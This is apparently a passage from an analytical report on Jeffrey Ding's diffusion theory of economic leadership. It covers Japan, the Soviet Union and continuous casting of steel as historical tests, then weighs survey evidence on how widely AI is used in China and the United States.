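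Wei and Solingen regard this as some of the strongest evidence in Ding's book, because leading-sector theory appeared to predict a change of leadership that never came. A failed prediction can be a better test than an event that did happen, since it is harder to explain after the fact. But the test depends on which industry counts as the leading sector. The theory failed if it was consumer electronics or memory chips, but did rather well if it was computers, because the United States had dominated that industry from the start. Goodman's *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* records that the United States was the leading developer of computers by the early 1950s and had an overwhelming lead by the mid-1960s. American firms also led in microprocessors and packaged software. A substantial part of the productivity boom of the late 1990s came from the industries that made computers and chips,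 though retailers and wholesalers that used them also contributed.

The American success in computing looks much like the British success in steam, since each country led in both invention and use. Japan's case is more informative because Japan could buy American computers or make its own, so a lack of access doesn't explain its slow start in using them.

Japan had other problems in the 1990s. Share and property prices collapsed at the start of the decade, banks were left with bad loans for years, and the working-age population began to shrink in the middle of the decade. Ding accepts that fiscal and monetary policy contributed to the stall. It is difficult to say how much of the stall was due to Japan's supply of software engineers.

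### Population as an explanation for Japan

David Kang offers a simpler explanation for why Japan never overtook the United States: it had too few people. In the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, he gives the populations in the 1990s as 130 million and 350 million. By those figures, Japan would have needed nearly three times America's output per person to match the size of its economy. The American figure is too high, since the United States had about 250 million people in 1990. Ding is closer when he describes Japan's population as about half of America's. Japan would then have needed about twice the American output per person, which no large economy has come near.

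Ding replies that Japan was a serious challenger by his combined standard of size and efficiency. Japan's output per person peaked at about 85 per cent of the American level in the first half of the 1990s, and its total output peaked at 71 per cent in the same period.

Those two percentages can't both come from the same way of measuring. With half as many people as America and 85 per cent of the output per person, Japan would have about 43 per cent of America's total output. A total of 71 per cent would imply that the average Japanese produced 42 per cent more than the average American. The discrepancy almost certainly comes from prices. The yen was very strong in the mid-1990s, so converting Japanese output into dollars at the market exchange rate made it look large. The 85 per cent figure is typical of estimates that correct for Japan's high prices.

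The choice greatly changes Japan's score on Beckley's index, which multiplies total output by output per person. With the United States set at 1, Japan would score about 0.71 × 1.42, or 1.0, at market exchange rates, which would put the two countries level. Corrected for prices, Japan would score about 0.43 × 0.85, or 0.37. The corrected figure is the better guide to how productive an economy is, and on that figure Japan was never close to overtaking the United States. This supports Kang's argument, because if Japan was never likely to pull ahead, its failure to do so needs no special explanation.

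The same difficulty affects Ding's remark that China, with total output at about 65 per cent of America's, has further to go than Japan had at its peak. That figure uses market exchange rates. Adjusted for price differences, China's economy is already larger than America's, though its output per person is still far lower than Japan's was.

But population can't explain everything about Japan. It limits the size of an economy, but small countries can be extremely productive, and Japan's productivity stopped catching up with America's while its population was still growing. In his second argument, which does address productivity, Kang blames complacency and a refusal to carry out economic reforms. Japan's economy grew by 0.97 per cent a year between 1990 and 2019, and he calculates that at 3 per cent it would have reached about $11 trillion instead of $6.2 trillion. He thinks this explains more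 about Japan than any difference in the spread of technology.

Growth of 3 per cent was a demanding standard for a country with a shrinking workforce, so the missing $5 trillion overstates the cost of not reforming. "Unwillingness to reform" is also hard to separate from slow diffusion, because a shopkeeper protected from competition has little reason to buy a computer. If such protection was the main obstacle, Japan could have trained twice as many software engineers and too few service firms would still have wanted them.

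### The Soviet Union after 1950

The Soviet Union excelled at research and stagnated anyway, which makes it the best example for critics of invention-centred history. It launched the first satellite in 1957. By 1970 it was spending a larger share of its national product on research and development than any other country, and American officials worried that it was producing about twice as many science PhDs as the United States. But its productivity growth slowed severely in the 1970s. Ding (2024), in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, treats the American overestimate of Soviet strength as a warning about how people now judge China.

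The Soviet Union struggled to get new technology into ordinary factories. Ding's essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute cites a comparison of technological progress in nine fields across several countries, in which the Soviet Union ranked first in pioneering innovations and last in getting them adopted throughout the economy. A 1969 Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) report also found that the average technology in use in Soviet plants was behind that of the United States and Western Europe in every major branch of industry.

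Soviet central planning gave managers good reasons to avoid new methods. A factory director's bonus depended mainly on meeting the output target. Installing new equipment meant stopping production, which might cause the factory to miss its target. If the equipment worked, planners were likely to raise the next year's target. A factory that kept its old methods also didn't risk losing customers to a competitor. The system did much better when the leadership picked one goal and assigned the best people and materials to it, as it did with Sputnik.

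The Soviet case supports Ding's claim that research leadership does not keep an economy growing if firms fail to use the results. But it is hard to reconcile with Ding's view that countries differ in diffusion mainly because they differ in their supply of ordinary engineers, since the Soviet Union was a world leader in employing scientists and engineers. Not all of them were well trained for industrial work, and many worked for the armed forces. Still, the combination of so many engineers and such slow diffusion suggests that skills have little effect when firms have no reason to use them. Of the four cases, this is the most useful for judging whether engineers or institutions better explain growth, and it favours institutions.

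Soviet invention was also uneven. In computing, the general-purpose technology of the period, the Soviet Union had built working machines by the early 1950s but was soon far behind the United States, by Goodman's account. A defender of leading-sector theory could say that the Soviets lost because they led in rockets rather than computers. *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a study of Soviet technology imports, found that Soviet industries benefited most from foreign technology in fields where their own capabilities were already strong, which makes it even harder to separate invention from diffusion. Griffith and colleagues found much the same in rich countries.

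Americans also did not need to measure diffusion to see that Soviet growth was slowing. The CIA's *Watching the Bear* reports that the agency estimated growth in Soviet national product at only 2.5 per cent in 1963. President Lyndon Johnson sent a delegation to brief West European capitals on the finding, and the agency's figures did much to calm fears that the Soviet Union would soon overtake the United States. A very poor harvest in 1963 made the slowdown look worse than it was, but anyone who watched output as well as satellites had grounds for doubt well before 1969. Studies of technology in use helped more to explain the slowdown than to discover it.

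Other causes contributed too. The Soviet Union had grown by moving peasants into factories and investing a very large share of its output, and both bring diminishing returns. Military spending took much of what remained. Slow diffusion would have made these problems worse, because an economy that can't improve its methods has to keep adding labour and capital to grow.

### Continuous casting of steel

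The history of continuous casting, a steelmaking process, shows that an early start can bring little advantage. In the older method, workers poured molten steel into moulds, let it harden into ingots, then reheated the ingots and rolled them into slabs. In continuous casting, the molten steel runs through a water-cooled mould and emerges as a long strand that workers cut to length. The mill skips the reheating. It also wastes less metal, because it no longer has to trim and remelt the ends of every ingot.

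The Soviet Union adopted the process about five years before Japan. By 1980 the order had reversed.

| In 1980 | Soviet Union | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel output (million tonnes) | 148 | 111 | 101 |
| Share continuously cast | 10.7% | 59% | about 20% |
| Continuously cast steel (million tonnes) | 16 | 66 | 20 |

Suppose continuous casting saves 10 tonnes of metal in every 100 tonnes that a mill pours, which is roughly what steelmakers gained from it. The Soviet Union was making about 60 million tonnes of steel a year around 1960. If it had cast 2 per cent of that continuously during its five-year head start, it would have saved about 0.6 million tonnes in all:

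60 × 5 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.6.

In 1980 alone, the gap between its share and Japan's cost it about 7 million tonnes:

148 × (0.59 − 0.107) × 0.10 ≈ 7.1.

The savings missed through one year of low use were therefore more than ten times those gained from the five-year lead. The result depends little on the assumed saving, which affects both figures equally. It depends more on the 2 per cent, but even at 10 per cent the lead would have saved only 3 million tonnes.

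Planning was one cause of the low Soviet share. Plans rewarded steelworks largely for tonnage, so a director gained little by wasting less metal and risked a great deal by halting production to install a caster. The age of the plants also mattered. Most Soviet steel still came from open-hearth furnaces, which took many hours per batch, and a caster works best with a quick, regular supply of molten steel. Japan had built most of its large steelworks in the 1960s and early 1970s, with newer furnaces that suited continuous casting. It also imported nearly all its oil, which made saving fuel more attractive after prices jumped in 1973.

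The American figure is a reason not to put too much weight on planning, or on any single technology. The United States had a market economy and plenty of engineers, yet it cast only about a fifth of its steel continuously, because its firms had old mills that still worked. In the terms of the diffusion studies, its intensity of use was low for continuous casting but very high for computers. Japan was excellent at spreading continuous casting, which others had pioneered, but soon afterwards it was slow to spread computers.

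So a country may not have a general capacity for diffusion that carries over from one technology to the next. Ding could fairly reply that his theory is about general-purpose technologies, and continuous casting is useful only to metalworks. But then the steel example illustrates why use matters without testing his theory about great powers.

### Skills and computers in more countries

Four contests between a handful of great powers aren't enough to separate the effect of skills from that of the countries' other differences. Ding's book therefore includes a statistical test on a broader sample of countries, as Wei and Solingen, writing with Drezner and colleagues, explain. Ding found that countries with better training in software engineering have also adopted computers more widely, as his theory implies.

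A larger sample makes it less likely that the link between skills and computers is an accident of American and Japanese history, but it can't as easily show which causes which. Countries where many firms use computers need more software engineers, which gives universities there good reason to open more courses. Rich countries can also afford more computers and more training. Controlling for income helps with the problem of wealth but does less to show whether demand for engineers led to the training, unless the researcher can find training that expanded for reasons unrelated to demand, as it did at some American colleges after 1862.

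The test also covers only the first half of Ding's argument, that skills promote diffusion. The second half, that diffusion brings economic leadership, still rests on the case studies. There is no obvious way to test it on a large sample, because only a few countries have ever been in a position to lead the world economy.

### Few cases and many explanations

The United States won three of the four contests, so any lasting American advantage could account for most of the evidence. In all three periods it had a very large home market, abundant resources and openness to immigrants, as well as the decentralised universities that Ding emphasises. Historians can't tell from these cases which of these advantages mattered most, and would have a much better test if Germany or Japan had overtaken the United States after training more engineers.

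Ding's case selection is defensible but adds to the difficulty. Because his question is about great powers, he studies countries that ranked among the top six in a combined measure of economic size and efficiency. This leaves out smaller countries that spread technology well and became rich without becoming powerful. Wei and Solingen note that the best diffusers do not always become dominant states, and ask whether technology is necessary but not sufficient for dominance. The Soviet case has a different weakness. Ding uses it to illustrate a diffusion deficit when the country's decline is already known, so it can show what such a deficit looks like but not how often countries with one later stagnate.

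Scholars who agree that diffusion was decisive can still disagree about what caused it and which country is now better placed. In *Beyond the Frontier* (August 2026), the political scientist Simon Curtis draws on the same three industrial revolutions to argue that advantage comes from embedding technologies in the economy. He emphasises infrastructure, including the power grids, ports and highways that the American government helped build, and concludes that China is pulling ahead because its state plans such projects over decades. Ding emphasises engineering skills and decentralised universities, and concluded from much the same history that the United States was better placed. The Soviet failure is a problem for Curtis's argument because the Soviet state also planned and built on an enormous scale, but it isn't decisive, since China's firms compete with each other and Soviet firms mostly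 did not.

The cases rule out a strong version of leading-sector theory. German dyes, Japanese electronics and Soviet rockets show that a country can dominate a prominent new field, or a great deal of research, without becoming the leading economy. But the cases don't support the opposite extreme, that invention hardly matters. Britain and the United States, which did become the leading economies, were among the most inventive countries of their time, and there is no known example of a great power becoming the leading economy by adoption alone.

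The countries that lost out could also obtain the technologies they failed to adopt widely. Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843, but its methods reached Europe and America anyway. Japan could get computers, and the Soviet Union had continuous casting before Japan did. Ding's theory assumes this kind of access, and he argues in The New Bazaar that no country can monopolise innovation in a field as broad as electricity or AI. His cases are much weaker evidence about a technology that its leading producer could keep from rivals for decades, or one so powerful that a short period of exclusive use would be enough to secure a national advantage.

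## Whether China is good or bad at spreading technology

The argument that China would gain from a freeze relies on Jeffrey Ding's theory of diffusion, but Ding judged China to be poor at spreading technology. In his 2024 essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, he advised the United States to worry less about China overtaking it and more about China as a "peaking power" in a long slowdown.

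Anyone who uses the theory to predict that China would gain from a freeze has to show that this judgement is wrong or out of date. Ding himself has used it to calm fears about American restraint, telling a Senate committee that claims that American regulation would let China race ahead in AI "do not hold water" (Ding 2023, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*). He also said that Chinese language models trailed by years rather than months, which is no longer true, but his view of Chinese diffusion rests on separate evidence.

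### How Ding measured the deficit

Ding started from the Global Innovation Index, a yearly ranking by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. The index ranks countries on roughly 80 indicators and combines them into one score. That score mixes invention with use, so Ding took the 2020 edition apart:

1. He picked out indicators of innovation capacity, such as the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three firms.
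2. He picked out indicators that go with diffusion capacity, such as the strength of the links between businesses and universities.
3. He averaged each country's world ranks within each group.

A country that came 3rd, 10th and 26th on three indicators would have an average of 13, and a lower number is better.

| Average world rank, 2020 | Innovation | Diffusion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 | 33.4 |
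| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 | 15.0 |

China ranked only two places behind the United States in innovation but 20 places behind in diffusion. China's diffusion rank was 33 places below its innovation rank, while the gap for the United States was 15 places. Ding defines a diffusion deficit as a large gap between the two capacities, but this definition needs a cut-off, and it is not obvious why 33 places should count and 15 should not.

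A deficit also compares a country's diffusion with its own innovation. If Chinese laboratories stopped inventing, China's deficit would shrink even if its factories used no more technology than before. For a freeze, the relevant comparison is between how well China and the United States spread technology, so the 20 places between the two countries matter more than the 33 places between China's own averages.

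### Problems with averaging ranks

A gap of twenty places in a ranking could reflect a large or a small difference in how widely technology is used. Suppose the share of firms using some technology ranges from 40 to 50 per cent across forty countries. The last of these countries ranks about forty places below the first but trails it by only 10 percentage points. If the world leader is at 90 per cent and the runner-up at 60, the runner-up is only one place behind but trails by 30 points. Countries tend to bunch in the middle of such rankings, where China's diffusion average lies.

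Deciding which indicators measure diffusion capacity also takes judgement. WIPO's *China ranking in the Global Innovation Index 2023* (2023) ranks China 2nd for the development of its industrial clusters, 76th for research financed from abroad and 82nd for inflows of foreign investment. All three could be treated as signs of diffusion capacity, because methods spread between neighbouring firms and foreign investors bring methods with them. China's average rank on the three is 53, but it would be 2 with clusters alone and 79 with only the two foreign indicators. Ding used a longer list, which makes his average less sensitive to any one choice, but another researcher could reasonably have sorted the indicators differently. Research spending by top firms is also hard to classify, since Griffith and colleagues found that doing research helps an industry adopt what others have discovered.

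Country size affects the innovation and diffusion indicators differently. A country with thousands of universities is more likely to have three excellent ones, so indicators based on a country's top three favour China and the United States. The index measures foreign investment relative to the size of the economy, which favours small, open countries. This may be partly why both China and the United States look better at innovation than at diffusion. Size explains less of the gap between the two countries, since both are very large.

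Income explains more of that gap. China was a middle-income country in 2020, and its income per person would have placed it somewhat below 47th among the countries in the index. Its diffusion rank was therefore about as good as its income would suggest, or slightly better, while its innovation rank was unusually high for its income. China was still behind the United States in using technology, even if it did as well as other countries at its income level. But if that weakness came mainly from low income, it should fade as China gets richer, whereas a weakness in its institutions might last.

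Some of the indicators are based on opinion surveys. The 2020 score for links between businesses and universities came from a World Economic Forum questionnaire in which executives rated their own country on a scale from 1 to 7. Executives in different countries could have different standards, so they could give the same score to very different conditions.

### What newer editions of the index show

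China ranked 14th overall in the Global Innovation Index in 2020. *Global Innovation Index 2026* ranked it 10th for the second year running and the United States 3rd, according to Yicai Global's *China Retains 10th Spot in WIPO Ranking of World's Most Innovative Economies* (2026). But overall ranks can't show whether China got better at inventing technology or at using it.

Nobody can repeat Ding's calculation exactly on the newer editions, because WIPO keeps changing the indicators. In 2024, for example, it added a count of papers that universities and companies write together, according to WIPO's *Universities in high-Income Economies Lead worldwide in Collaboration and Global Reach*. WIPO warns that such changes affect comparisons between years.

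Some of the main inputs are still available. On the innovation side, WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2023* (2023) ranked China 2nd for the research spending of its top firms and 3rd for its top universities, with the United States 1st on both. Inputs closer to diffusion are harder to find. WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2024* (2024) ranked China 5th for infrastructure, 11th for business sophistication, 22nd for human capital and research, and 44th for institutions. Business sophistication comes nearest to what Ding wanted to measure, since it covers skilled employment, links between organisations and the absorption of outside knowledge. A rank of 11th is far better than an average of 47th, but the category also includes research that businesses do themselves, which counts as innovation. The rank of a combined score is also usually better than the average of its component ranks. A country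 that ranks 30th on each of ten indicators will often rank well above 30th overall, because most others do badly on at least one.

The newer editions therefore suggest that the deficit may have narrowed, but they don't include a figure comparable to 47.2. They also provide little evidence about AI, because most of their indicators measure research, finance, education and trade rather than how firms use software.

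### Cloud computing and business software

Direct counts of technology in use avoid most of these problems. The most striking count in Ding's work is for cloud computing, in which a firm rents computing power and software over the internet instead of running its own machines. According to an index Ding cites, more than 85 per cent of American firms used the cloud in 2018, and the Chinese share was less than half as large. The gap matters for AI because most firms reach AI models through the cloud.

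Small firms were further behind. Ding reports in *China's AI Implementation Gap* that only 5 per cent of China's small and medium-sized firms used cloud hosting in 2013. A 2020 market report found that fewer than a tenth had started projects that use data to make predictions, such as forecasting demand or managing a supply chain. There is no American figure to compare this with, and many small American firms weren't doing this in 2020 either. Ding also found that Chinese companies had been slow to adopt smart sensors and the industrial software that helps design parts and run production lines. His sources for this include a 2019 report from the research arm of Alibaba, which sells cloud services and so had a commercial interest in the view that Chinese firms needed to buy more technology.

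He put industrial robots on the same list. That item is now out of date, since China installs more robots each year than the rest of the world combined.

According to Ding, China moved slowly to the cloud partly because internet censorship and rules on where data must be kept cut small firms off from foreign services such as Dropbox and from material on servers outside China. Large state-owned companies also hesitated to hand their data to an outside provider because they worried about security. Ding gives little weight here to a shortage of engineers, the main cause in his general theory. As in the Soviet case, rules and incentives seem to have mattered at least as much as skills.

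Some of these obstacles may slow the adoption of AI less than they slowed the adoption of the cloud. A state-owned company that won't send its data to an outside provider can download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines. It could then use AI heavily and still rank low in a survey of cloud use. Small firms can rarely do this because they would need expensive chips and someone who knows how to set them up.

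Ding's other standard figure for computer use comes from the ICT Development Index of the International Telecommunication Union, another UN agency. In the 2017 report Ding used, China ranked 83rd, 67 places behind the United States. The ranking is weak evidence about business because the index drew on such things as mobile subscriptions, households with a computer and years of schooling, and did not measure how firms used computers. Much of rural China was still poor at the time, which would have lowered the country's rank even if factories and offices were adopting new software quickly.

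China's productivity figures are consistent with slow diffusion but don't establish it. Growth in total factor productivity fell from 2.8 per cent a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis to 0.7 per cent in the decade after it. Ding also cites an estimate that productivity shrank by 0.5 per cent a year between 2010 and 2017. But he attributes part of the fall to wasteful spending on infrastructure and acknowledges that productivity growth slowed in many other countries too.

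### How many engineers can apply AI

Ding thinks graduate counts make China look stronger than it is. China produces more science and engineering graduates than the United States, but many of them have had poor training, and he estimates that China has less than half as many people who work with AI. To allow for quality, he counted the universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference. In 2020 and 2021, the United States had 159, or one for every 2 million people, and China had 29, or one for every 49 million.

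The test is an odd choice for Ding because he argues that ordinary engineers matter more than star scientists, and a paper at a leading conference is a sign of research talent. A technical college could train hundreds of competent AI engineers without employing anyone who publishes, and a famous university could do excellent research but teach badly. Ding intends the test as a minimum standard for teaching. He reasonably assumes that people who have never worked at the frontier of a fast-moving field will struggle to teach it. That assumption was stronger in 2021, when using AI often meant training a model, than it is now, when a firm can do a lot with a finished model and a good programmer.

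His evidence on links between universities and companies fits the theory more closely. From 2015 to 2019, American universities and companies jointly published more than twice as many AI papers as their Chinese counterparts. China's state news agency, Xinhua, listed the lack of technical exchange between universities and industry among the five main weaknesses of the country's AI workforce.

The Chinese government also favoured invention in its budgets. In his 2023 testimony to the congressional commission on China, Ding noted that China's public spending on education in 2018 was a smaller share of its economy than in Brazil, Malaysia, Mexico or South Africa. China spent a far larger share on research than they did. The government also met its research targets more reliably than its education targets. One explanation, similar to Drezner's point about politicians and long delays, is that better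 schooling takes longer to produce visible technical progress.

The government has since tried to train more people for AI. The education ministry approved an undergraduate degree in AI in 2018, and many universities soon offered it. In a survey published in February 2021, 7 per cent of people in computer vision had studied it. The first full classes of the four-year course would have graduated around 2022 or 2023, so Ding's data are too early to show whether the policy worked, as he acknowledged. A white paper by the technology company Baidu and a Zhejiang University institute found that many universities lacked the computers and data to give students practical experience. China's labour ministry reported a shortage of 5 million AI workers, though a shortage can also be a sign that firms want to adopt AI quickly.

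### Electric cars, mobile payments and high-speed rail

The obvious objection to Ding is that China has spread several technologies faster than any other country. According to the International Energy Agency, nearly half of the new cars sold in China in 2024 were electric or plug-in hybrids, compared with about a tenth in the United States. Phone payments became routine within a few years. China opened its first 350-kilometre-an-hour railway in 2008, using trains based on Japanese and European designs, and by the end of 2024 it had more high-speed track than all other countries combined. These are diffusion in the strict sense, since much of the original technology came from abroad.

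Ding accepts that China has done well in mobile payments and high-speed rail, but he regards both as exceptions to the trend. Neither required much of ordinary firms. A noodle shop can take phone payments by taping a printed QR code to the counter, while the two companies that run the main payment systems do the difficult work. A national railway needs one determined buyer with a lot of money. Installing new planning software in 10,000 furniture factories is different because each factory has to decide to do it and find someone who can make it work.

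China's successes also had favourable starting points. Few Chinese shoppers had credit cards, so phone payments didn't have to displace them. In the United States cards worked well, and shops had little reason to change, much like the factory owners who kept their steam shafts. But the lack of an older technology can't fully explain China's successes, because many Chinese firms had little old software to replace and were still slow to move to the cloud.

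Electric cars fit Ding's reply less well. Buying one is a consumer's decision, but making millions of them cheaply requires thousands of suppliers to learn new methods, and the work draws on chemistry, electronics and software. An economy that was generally bad at getting technology into firms would struggle to do that. However, cars are only one industry, and the example also fits leading-sector theory, because a few strong firms dominate a new, fast-growing sector and export much of what they make.

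Japan was strong in electronics, but its service industries were slow to adopt computers. China could repeat this pattern, with excellent battery factories but many offices, clinics and small workshops that change little. However, manufacturing is a much larger share of China's economy than of America's, so strength in factories alone would help China more than it would help the United States.

Ding's distinction between showcase successes and ordinary use is sound, but people can use it to dismiss any success after the fact. If phone payments don't count because consumers use them, trains because the state buys them, and cars because they are one industry, little could count. The fair test is use by ordinary firms in unglamorous industries, provided researchers apply it to both countries. On evidence from before 2020, China does badly on that test in cloud computing and probably in business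 software.

### Open-weight models and Ding's later position

In March 2025 Kaiser Kuo, the host of Sinica, asked Ding whether China's powerful technology companies and its new enthusiasm for open source might be closing the deficit. They also discussed how Ding might change the China chapter in a second edition of his book. Ding restated his theory as a question of who builds the best channels between "their Silicon Valleys and their Iowa Cities" (he grew up in Iowa City, a university town). He made the same argument in Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), published that December. The published notes for the two programmes include no new measurement or reversal of his verdict on China, and his detailed case for a deficit remains the one he made between 2023 and 2024.

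That case does suggest how much open-weight models could help. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding drew on a 2023 report by the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone, which found that many companies did not really use large models. General models did poorly on specialised industrial tasks, adapting them took costly labour and computing, and buyers had no good way to compare the many models on offer. Open-weight models reduce the cost of adaptation, since firms pay no licence fee and can build on adaptations that others have published. Better models have also eased the difficulty with specialised tasks. But a free download doesn't help a manager choose a model or decide what to change in the business, and having more than 100 Chinese models to pick from may have made the choice harder.

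Censorship, another obstacle on Ding's list, now looks less serious. Draft rules of April 2023 would have made developers guarantee the truth of their training data, which is hardly possible for text from across the internet, but the government later relaxed some of the provisions. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) found that Chinese companies had built models that compete on the world market despite the controls. Success abroad is only indirect evidence about use in China, where the rules still apply to services for the public. But the controls should matter less in industry than in consumer chatbots, because industrial uses such as scheduling repairs in a cement works seldom involve politics.

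Other observers have become more confident than Ding about China's prospects. Wu (2026), in *Are the US' AI models better than China's?*, argues that China is reducing the profits of premium American AI with models that are cheap enough and good enough for mass adoption. Choyleva (2026), in *China is betting on spreading AI*, goes further, arguing that China is already deploying AI widely while still pursuing the frontier. If she is right, Ding's measurement is out of date for AI. Wu's argument challenges it less, because American firms can download the same cheap models. If those firms have more engineers who can put the models to work, as Ding believed in 2024, the models could help the United States at least as much as China.

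## How widely AI is used in China and the United States

Published estimates of the share of Chinese people who use AI range from 16 to 89 per cent. Choyleva's claim that China is already deploying AI widely could be supported or contradicted, depending on which estimate is used. The estimates differ mostly because researchers counted different groups of people and defined AI use differently.

### Four meanings of adoption

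The loosest definition of AI adoption counts anyone who has tried it, even if they asked a chatbot only one question in six months. A stricter definition requires regular use, such as every week. Surveys of firms usually count a business as a user if it uses AI anywhere, so an insurer with 500 employees qualifies if one of them drafts advertisements with a chatbot. Most surveys would record the same answer for an insurer that had reorganised its work around AI by letting it settle simple claims, moving staff to the disputed ones and rewriting its procedures to match.

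In Ding's theory, national advantage depends on many industries reorganising their work around a new technology. The factory owners who bought electric motors but kept their shafts would have counted as adopters in most surveys. Counts of people who have tried AI are a better measure of Comin and Mestieri's adoption lag than of intensity of use. These counts have some value, because employees who know what a chatbot can do are more likely to notice where it would help their employer. But a country could lead the world in trying AI and still gain little productivity from it.

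### Where the figures come from

China's official count, from the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), was 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026). Generative AI produces text, images or computer code. The users made up 42.8 per cent of the population, up from 17.6 per cent a year earlier. CNNIC counts anyone who used such a product in the previous six months, according to China Innovation Watch's *China Gen-AI Market Insights April 2026* (2026). The newsletter compares China's share with the 54.6 per cent of working-age Americans who use generative AI and concludes that China is behind. The American figure, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis published in November 2025, comes from an online survey that asked people aged 18 to 64 whether they used generative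 AI at work or elsewhere.

Microsoft estimates AI use in both countries by the same method. It takes anonymised data from its own products and adjusts for each country's mix of devices, internet access and population, according to its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). It estimates that 28.3 per cent of Americans aged 15 to 64 used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The Wire China (2026) gives Microsoft's figure for China as 16.3 per cent. That was also Microsoft's world average for the same period, so someone may have confused the two, but the match could easily be a coincidence. An earlier Microsoft estimate for China was 15.4 per cent, according to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, and a rise of about a point would be in line with the rest of the world.

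S&P Global's *China leads the charge in GenAI adoption in Asia-Pacific* (2026) reports that 89 per cent of the online Chinese adults surveyed had used AI tools in the past year.

CSIS reports that in an often-quoted 2024 survey by Coleman Parkes Research and SAS, an American data-analysis software company, 83 per cent of Chinese organisations said they were using generative AI, compared with 65 per cent of American ones. American organisations were more likely to say they had fully implemented it, at 24 per cent compared with 19 per cent in China.

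The newest American data on firms come from a US Census Bureau survey. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis of the survey by the consultancy Kent Applied, covers data up to 1 November 2026, when 25.0 per cent of firms with employees said they had used AI in the previous two weeks.

| Origin and date | Who was counted | What counted as use | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
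| Microsoft, second half of 2025 | People aged 15 to 64 | Any use in the period, estimated from device data | 16.3% (from The Wire China) | 28.3% |
| CNNIC, December 2025 | Whole population | Any use in the past six months | 42.8% (602 million people) | – |
| St. Louis Fed, 2025 | People aged 18 to 64 | Said they used it, at work or elsewhere | – | 54.6% |
| S&P Global, 2026 | Adults online | Any use in the past year | 89% | – |
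| SAS, 2024 | Organisations | Using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| SAS, 2024 | Organisations | Fully implemented generative AI | 19% | 24% |
| Census Bureau, November 2026 | Firms with employees | Any business function in the past two weeks | – | 25.0% |

### Why the figures for people disagree

The comparison between 42.8 and 54.6 per cent divides by different populations. CNNIC's percentage is a share of all 1.4 billion people in China, including infants and the very old, whereas the American survey leaves out everyone under 18 or over 64. China has roughly 980 million people aged 15 to 64. If nine in ten of its 602 million users are in that age group, their share of it is

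602 × 0.9 ÷ 980 ≈ 0.55,

the same as the American figure. The nine in ten is a guess, and at eight in ten the share would be 49 per cent. The American survey is also a few months older, and use was growing in both countries. The fairest reading is that by the end of 2025 working-age people in China and the United States were about equally likely to have used AI.

Microsoft's estimates put the United States far ahead, but the one for China is almost certainly too low. CSIS calculated that Microsoft's figure of 15.4 per cent meant about 150 million Chinese users in early 2025. TechNode (2026) reports that QuestMobile, a company that tracks app use, counted 499 million monthly users of stand-alone AI apps in China in May 2026, up 85.4 per cent in a year. That implies about 269 million in May 2025, far above Microsoft's total. App counts can be too high if they count a person with two phones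 twice, but QuestMobile's also leaves out the AI that phone makers build into their devices. Microsoft's products give it limited data on people who use Chinese apps on phones. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), which republishes the estimates, warns that coverage is limited in parts of China.

S&P Global's figure is high partly because its online survey missed the fifth of the Chinese population that was not online at the end of 2025. Even if 89 per cent of everyone online had used AI, that would be only about 71 per cent of the population. S&P Global also surveyed only adults, asked about use over a whole year and did so after several more months of rapid growth. People who answer online surveys probably also use new apps more than most.

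Microsoft's data are more useful for comparing the United States with other rich countries, where its coverage should be better. The United States ranked 24th in the world in the second half of 2025 and 21st in early 2026. It was still 21st in the second quarter, with 33.0 per cent, while Ireland, France and Norway were close to 50 per cent, according to IT之家's *微软报告* (2026), a Chinese technology site's summary of the latest edition. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* contrasts this rank with the country's first place in AI innovation. In Ding's terms, that looks like an American diffusion deficit. But the data measure how many people have used a chatbot, and French firms have not necessarily changed how they work more than American firms have.

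### What firms report

The U.S. Census Bureau sends its survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) traces a change in its question about AI. Until November 2025 the bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and then it began asking about "any of its business functions". A bakery that used a chatbot to write job advertisements could truthfully have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share answering yes rose from about 12 per cent in September 2025 to about 30 per cent by February 2026. Some of that increase was growth in AI use, but most of it must have come from the new wording.

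In October 2026 the bureau changed the wording again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with a presidential order. The overall share barely changed, from 24.6 per cent in the last survey with the old term to 24.2 per cent in the first with the new one.

Use has grown steadily between these changes. In Kent Applied's table it rises from 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025 to 25.0 per cent at the start of November 2026. If that pace continued, half of American firms would use AI for something by early 2030. Firms have so far predicted their own use fairly well. At the start of 2025, about 9 per cent planned to be using AI within six months, and adoption in June matched those plans (Federal Reserve, 2026). More recently, firms have slightly exceeded their expectations. In the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026),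 which covers the period up to early May, between 20 and 23 per cent expected to be using AI six months later.

Most American firms are very small, so the share of firms using AI understates the share of workers employed at such firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that the 18 per cent of firms using AI around the end of 2025 employed 32 per cent of workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the 18 per cent with a survey of individuals, about 41 per cent of whom used generative AI for work. An owner who fills in the census form may not know that the bookkeeper uses a chatbot, or may not count that as the business using AI.

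Surveys of executives give much higher numbers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 per cent of firms used AI. Such surveys tend to reach larger and better-organised companies, which probably also helps explain the 65 per cent that SAS found for the United States. Its figure of 83 per cent for China may be high for the same reason.

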